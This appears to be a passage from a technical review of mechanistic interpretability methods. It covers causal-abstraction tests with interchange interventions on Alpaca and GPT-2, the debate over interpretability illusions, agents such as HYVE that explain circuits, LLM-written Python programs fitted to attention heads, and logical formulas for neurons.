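| Bracket identity | The whole range, as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

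Suppose the base amount is 5.00 dollars and its range is 3.50 to 8.50, so the answer is yes. The source amount is 1.00 dollar and its range is 2.00 to 6.00. Under the left-boundary program, the variable swapped in from the source indicates that the amount is too low, so the answer should change to no. Under the midpoint program, the swap changes the midpoint from 6.00 to 4.00. The base amount is still 1.00 from the midpoint, which is less than half the width of the base range (2.50), so the answer should stay yes.

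For each program, the researchers used Boundless DAS to search for a rotation that would make such swaps work. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs. Each rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

They accepted the two boundary programs and rejected the other two. The rejected programs still did better than chance, scoring 0.40 and 0.48 on a scale where the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy is 1. Both boundary programs scored above 1.

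A rotation has so many adjustable numbers that it could simply have fitted the training examples, so it needs to be tested on new prompts. A rotation trained on one price range worked equally well on another, with an IIA of 0.95. IIA was still 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On a model of the same design with random weights, the search reached an IIA of 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and this fell to zero on new prompts.

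Interventions therefore cut the list from four programs to two. The two remaining programs are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. The rejections apply only to the places that the researchers searched. The price range comes before the amount in the prompt, and Alpaca has to store something about it there, so the bracket-identity program could be right about those earlier tokens and wrong about the later ones. The rejections also depend on restricting the map to rotations, since all four programs would probably pass with the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues.

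### Different programs for different inputs

An IIA of 0.70 is hard to interpret because the program could be roughly right on all inputs, or exactly right on some and wrong on others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore allows a different program for each group of inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could use rotations to find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fully passed the test, though X + Y did better than X + Z or Y + Z. They suggest this is because the model processes the numbers from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

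To build a combined program, they first test every candidate on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. For each candidate, they then collect the largest group of inputs they can find on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest group gets those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the rest. Any inputs left over go to a trivial program whose only variable is the final answer. This program always passes the threshold but explains nothing. The strength of a combined program is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial program.

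Their second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. With interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at 100%, no single program covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of programs covered 75% and another covered 88%.

These figures overstate the improvement, because combining programs also creates far more candidates. With two programs and the trivial one, there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to assign 64 inputs to programs. Pîslar and colleagues choose the assignment after seeing which swaps succeed, and it doesn't have to follow any rule a person could state. They also score each program only on swaps within its own group. If the program's variable has the same value throughout the group, the program predicts that no swap will change the answer, so even a part of the network that does nothing would pass.

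### Pathways that the intervention creates

An intervention can also produce the right output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so it is dormant.

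Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and swap only the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase together. This changes h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 but leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ at 1. The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. In an ordinary run, h₁ carries information about x but does not affect the output, while h₂ can affect the output but carries no information about x. The swap moves information from h₁ into h₂, so it wrongly suggests that this direction normally carries x to the output. The gender example from Pythia works the same way.

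They propose removing the disconnected part of the direction to test whether the swap still works. They applied this test to indirect object identification in GPT-2, where the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. In the table, a shift of 100% means the swap, on average, removes the model's preference for the right name.

| What they swapped | Shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
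| The whole MLP in one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction looks like a dormant pathway. It has an effect that the whole MLP doesn't have, and most of that effect disappears in the test. The residual-stream direction passes the test. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLPs, because at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output.

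Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a genuine pathway. In the copying network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Swapping along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. The arithmetic doesn't support the claim, in a footnote in the reply, that rescaling makes the loss larger. The dormant direction also gives 5 after rescaling. In both cases the remainder points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. The copying network is therefore too simple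 to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, up to 768 directions affect the MLP's output, so the test can give different results for different directions.

Their other main objection is that the effect is small. They say an IIA of 4.2% would normally count as a failure to find anything, so there is little to explain away. The measure of shift can also mislead, they add, because a model that goes from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence in a name has shifted by about half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of half still matters, since three such components together would change the answer.

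Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the swap reveals a real fact about how the network responds. It does, but a synthesized program should describe what the network does on ordinary inputs, so it should leave out a pathway that only an intervention can activate. The objection is less serious for Alpaca, where the researchers swapped parts of the residual stream and IIA was high, but they did not run this test.

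### Generating the candidates

The researchers in the Alpaca study could reject only programs they had thought of, as they acknowledge. A program synthesizer might consider thousands. Testing them all this way would take a lot of compute, because each candidate needs a new rotation trained for every layer, token position and random start. For Alpaca, that meant 21 training runs per candidate at each position.

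An alternative is to use failed swaps to choose the next candidate. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They started with a program whose only variable was the final answer. Its IIA was 0.78 at one place in layer 7. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which almost all swaps succeeded. "A and B" was always false in one group, so the answer there depended only on C, and always true in the other. They therefore added "A and B" as a variable and, using a rotation, located it nearly perfectly elsewhere in the layer. Repeating the procedure on the new variable separated A from B.

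Finding the variable "A and B" is also evidence against the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input but never computes "A and B". Li and colleagues call their method a structured program search, but someone must still choose the task and the first candidate, and supply features that can describe the groups, such as the truth values of A, B and C.

The method was less successful at finding new variables in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was supposed to store the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within two groups, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so the high accuracy within these groups is weak evidence that the subspace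 stores language. They likewise conclude that it doesn't represent language in general.

Other work automates different parts of the process. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the researcher writes only the possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce, and the method learns the subspace. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) propose learning the high-level model itself from low-level measurements, and give conditions under which its variables can be identified.

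Language models can also propose explanations and test them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built HYVE, an agent that receives a circuit and some example inputs and outputs, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* For each component, HYVE inspects the activations, proposes a role in plain English, and writes code to test the proposal with interventions. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. The researchers tested HYVE on 84 circuits from InterpBench, whose programs are known.

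With the best language model for each measure, HYVE correctly assigned 79% of components to one of five general roles and correctly described the overall task of 83% of circuits. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% of components. HYVE's detailed descriptions of components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Most failures came from the tests rather than the ideas being tested. For example, GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

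On a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, the results depended heavily on the model behind the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of ten components correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it assumed that the network used information that was merely readable from its activations. An agent may also remember the published explanation of a well-known circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies a similar agent, warns of this problem, and Khan and colleagues therefore left indirect object identification out of their benchmark.

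The agent can often guess the task from the examples, so the 83% partly reflects black-box inference. Without the testing step, the score fell to 69%. On a subset of 31 circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same language model for both. Each described the task correctly for 77% of the circuits, although Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four.

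## Programs fitted to attention heads in language models

Hayes and colleagues have a language model write a short Python program for each attention head of four pretrained models. The program itself is the explanation, whereas HYVE describes components in plain English and uses code only to test its descriptions. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who rewrote whole small transformers, they work one head at a time. This splits one enormous search into many small ones, much as separate values for f and g did in the search for force laws.

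### Writing a program for a head

Each program takes a text and returns a matrix of how much each token attends to every other token. An earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, has some simple examples. One of them, slightly shortened, describes a head in which each token attends to the next:

```
def next_token(tokens):
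    n = len(tokens)
    A = zeros(n, n)
    A[0, 0] = A[n-1, 0] = 1
    for i in range(1, n-1):
        A[i, i+1] = 1
    return A
```

If the text is "the cat sat" between a start marker and an end marker, "cat" attends to "sat", "sat" attends to the end marker, and both markers attend to the start marker. Only a model like BERT, which reads text in both directions, can have such a head. In GPT-2 and the two Llama models that Hayes and colleagues studied, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

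The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and record every head's attention matrices.
2. List the largest 2.5% of a head's attention weights in a prompt, together with their tokens, and ask Claude Sonnet 4 for Python functions that predict the matrix from the text. The functions can use standard software for analysing grammar.
3. Keep the function whose matrices come closest to the recorded ones. Show Claude the texts on which it did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new stories.
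4. Once every head has a program, try all the programs written for a model on each of its heads, and choose the best one for each head.

Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for about $150 in API fees, or roughly nine cents per head. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models. The paper's abstract gives the number as fewer than 1,000, probably because each head's best program comes from its own model's library, and the largest of those has 704.

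### Measuring the fit

Hayes and colleagues score a program by intersection over union (IoU). If A is the head's matrix and B is the program's, then

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over all entries. Take a text with two tokens:

| | Head | Program |
|---|---|---|
| First token's attention | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second token's attention | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |

The smaller values add up to 1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8 and the larger ones to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the IoU is 1.8/2.2, or 82%. The first row had to match, because the first token can attend only to itself.

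If every row sums to one, the share of attention that the program puts in the same place as the head is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). This share is 90% in this example, and an IoU of 79% corresponds to a share of 88%.

These are the average scores of the best programs:

| Model | Heads | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% |

The programs matched BERT's 144 heads less closely than they matched the other models' heads. On average, the best programs clearly beat two baselines, uniform attention and attention to random tokens. A program that always attends to the first token would have been a harder baseline to beat, since many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to that token.

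Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%, which the averages obscure. They suggest that larger models are easier to fit because each head has a narrower function. But their evidence comes from only three models, which differ in more than size. In an appendix, they also describe Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with the averages above.

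### Replacing heads and deleting them

To test whether a program can do a head's job, Hayes and colleagues replace the head's attention matrix in the running model with the program's. The head still uses its learned weights to determine what information it copies from each token, so the test only covers which tokens the head attends to.

They replaced the best-fitting heads first and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without significantly reducing scores. When they used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads raised its perplexity by more than 1,000%.

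That comparison may make the programs look better than they are. A fairer control is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. If a model performs just as well with a head zeroed as with a program in its place, its performance with the program is weak evidence that the program does what the head did.

Deleting a head can do much less damage than making it follow a positional pattern. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models learn to put this surplus attention on the first token. The vector that the head copies from the first token is often close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Deleting the head therefore changes little, as does replacing its attention with a program that always attends to the first token. A pattern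 that makes the head attend elsewhere adds information that the model does not normally receive at that point, which probably explains the 1,000%.

Such heads are common. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. Selecting heads only by their attention to the first token identified fewer than 5%. The size of a head's output was usually a better guide. So a head's attention matrix, which is all that Hayes and colleagues' programs try to match, is a poor indicator of whether the head matters.

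Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could delete only about 8% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B, far fewer than the 30–40% that Hayes and colleagues could replace with programs, so some of those programs may contribute to the model's performance. But the two studies used different benchmarks and chose heads differently. Comparing replacement with deletion on the same heads would provide much better evidence.

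Some models answered questions slightly better after programs replaced a few of their attention heads, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that this may be a pruning effect. If so, the improvement came from removing the original heads and isn't evidence that the programs reproduced them.

Hayes and colleagues also had the language model sort the programs into six categories, such as first-token programs and syntactic ones. In GPT-2, first-token programs dominate the early layers, and syntactic ones are more common in the middle layers. If the categories describe what heads do, programs from the wrong category should do clearly worse as replacements for a head than programs from the right one. Hayes and colleagues warn that the categories are coarse and may hide significant differences in behaviour. A label like "syntactic" therefore describes a head's function only roughly, even when the program's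 score is high.

Programs with higher IoU raised perplexity less when inserted, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model. This is some evidence in the programs' favour, but heads that mostly attend to the first token are both easy to fit and often harmless to delete. Such heads could produce part of the correlation even if the programs missed everything the heads contribute.

### What a 90% score can miss

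Suppose a head reads a text of 100 tokens. At 95 positions, it puts all its attention on the first token and contributes nothing. At the other five, it finds the name of the person the story is about and copies it. A program that always attends to the first token matches 95 rows and misses five, so its IoU is

95 / (95 + 5 + 5) = 90%

The program would rank among the better ones in the library, although it leaves out the only thing the head does, so replacing the head with it would have the same effect as deleting the head. Perplexity might hardly change either, if other heads also carry the name or if few predictions depend on the name.

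The example is invented, but Hayes and colleagues report that many parts of Llama-3B resemble it, attending mainly to the first token and occasionally doing something else. To test a program for such a head, one could score the program only at positions where the head attends to other tokens. One could also compare the effects of replacing the head with the program and deleting the head, using texts where those positions matter.

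### Ambiguity within a head

An attention matrix is an unusually good target in one respect, because its rows and columns already stand for particular tokens. Researchers can therefore compare it directly with a program's output, without an alignment map. This avoids a problem with hidden states, where an unrestricted map could act as a lookup table and turn a bad match into a good one.

But the comparison covers only the attention matrices. The head calculates its matrix from queries and keys and the program calculates its own from the text, but nobody checks whether their intermediate steps correspond. At the level of the individual head, this is again black-box synthesis, with texts as inputs and attention matrices as outputs.

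Suppose a head attends from each verb to its subject. One program could parse the sentence to find the subject, and another could choose the nearest noun before the verb. Both choose "dog" in "The dog barks". In "The dog near the trees barks", the first still chooses "dog" but the second chooses "trees". TinyStories has simple sentences, so the two programs might get nearly the same score. More varied texts would distinguish them. If two programs used different methods but always chose the same word, one would have to look at the head's queries and keys to distinguish them.

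For many heads, the best-fitting program in the library was one Claude had written for a different head, without seeing the matrices of the head it fitted. This suggests that the recorded matrices only loosely determine a program.

Many programs in the library are probably near copies, especially those that attend to the first token, and the best-scoring program may beat the head's own program by a tiny margin, so this result doesn't mean that each of these heads has many different explanations. A better measure would count how many programs with different behaviour score almost as well as the best. Hayes and colleagues see the result as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads. That may be true of the attention patterns, but heads in different layers receive different hidden states and could compute the same pattern in different ways.

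### Formulas for neurons

The same ambiguity arises with single neurons. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) studies logical formulas, such as "(cat or car) and white", that explain neurons in image-recognition networks. Each formula picks out regions of the images, and its score is the intersection over union (IoU) between those regions and the ones where the neuron is most active.

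Researchers usually search for such formulas with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial formulas at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find a formula with the highest possible score within a length limit. It returned a different formula from beam search for 9% of the neurons they examined in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Most of the new formulas scored higher, but some only tied with the old ones, as happened for about one neuron in ten in the third network.

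For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the new search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which scored the same. The formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which the dataset doesn't contain. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first makes an exception that the dataset can't test. But the second implies that the neuron would respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which is also untested. Even a perfect search can't settle the question without an image of that scene.

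Where the two searches disagreed, even the optimal formulas had an average IoU below 8% in all three networks, so they describe only a small part of when these neurons are active.

The language in which explanations are written affects how many there seem to be. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 with structured patterns, such as a political title followed by a last name. These patterns were about as accurate as English descriptions and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two English-language methods. The fixed vocabulary also made descriptions of similar features more consistent, which removes some differences that are only in wording. However, the patterns are still mainly summaries of the texts that activate a feature.

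### Using the queries and keys

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, take their rules from a head's weights. They use sparse autoencoders to break the vectors entering and leaving GPT-2's attention heads into features, and then calculate two scores:

attention score = qᵀ W_QᵀW_K k
value score = kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here q is a feature of the current token, k is a feature of an earlier token and u is an output feature. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the head's queries, its keys and the values it copies. If both scores are high, the head attends to the earlier token and activates the output feature. In one first-layer head, the resulting rule activates a feature when "then" follows an earlier "If".

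The weights also reveal rules that are often hard to see in recorded examples. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature most strongly would see web addresses and have no reason to suspect an exception. Friedman and colleagues tested such exceptions for first-layer features by adding the distracting word to the text. The features' average activation fell with each copy added.

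About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit got worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 cases where it was completely inactive. The rules also depend on which features the sparse autoencoders found.

Other researchers look for the relevant variables inside the queries and keys. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for finding the subspaces of queries and keys that hold a feature. The method passed intervention tests on attention heads trained on a task with known features, and the paper then applies it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen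 3 4B.

Researchers could use these subspaces to test a synthesized program's intermediate steps. If a program finds a verb's subject by parsing, they could look in the keys for information about the subject's grammatical role, swap it between two nouns, and check whether the attention moves to the other noun. Under the nearest-noun program, the attention would stay where it was.

McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the whole process by which networks generate certain representations with an equation that builds a symbolic structure, and the networks still behaved largely the same. In language models, McCoy could also change behaviour in specific ways by editing the representations according to that structure. Deleting an unimportant component can also leave behaviour unchanged, but it would not produce the specific changes that the equation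 predicts.
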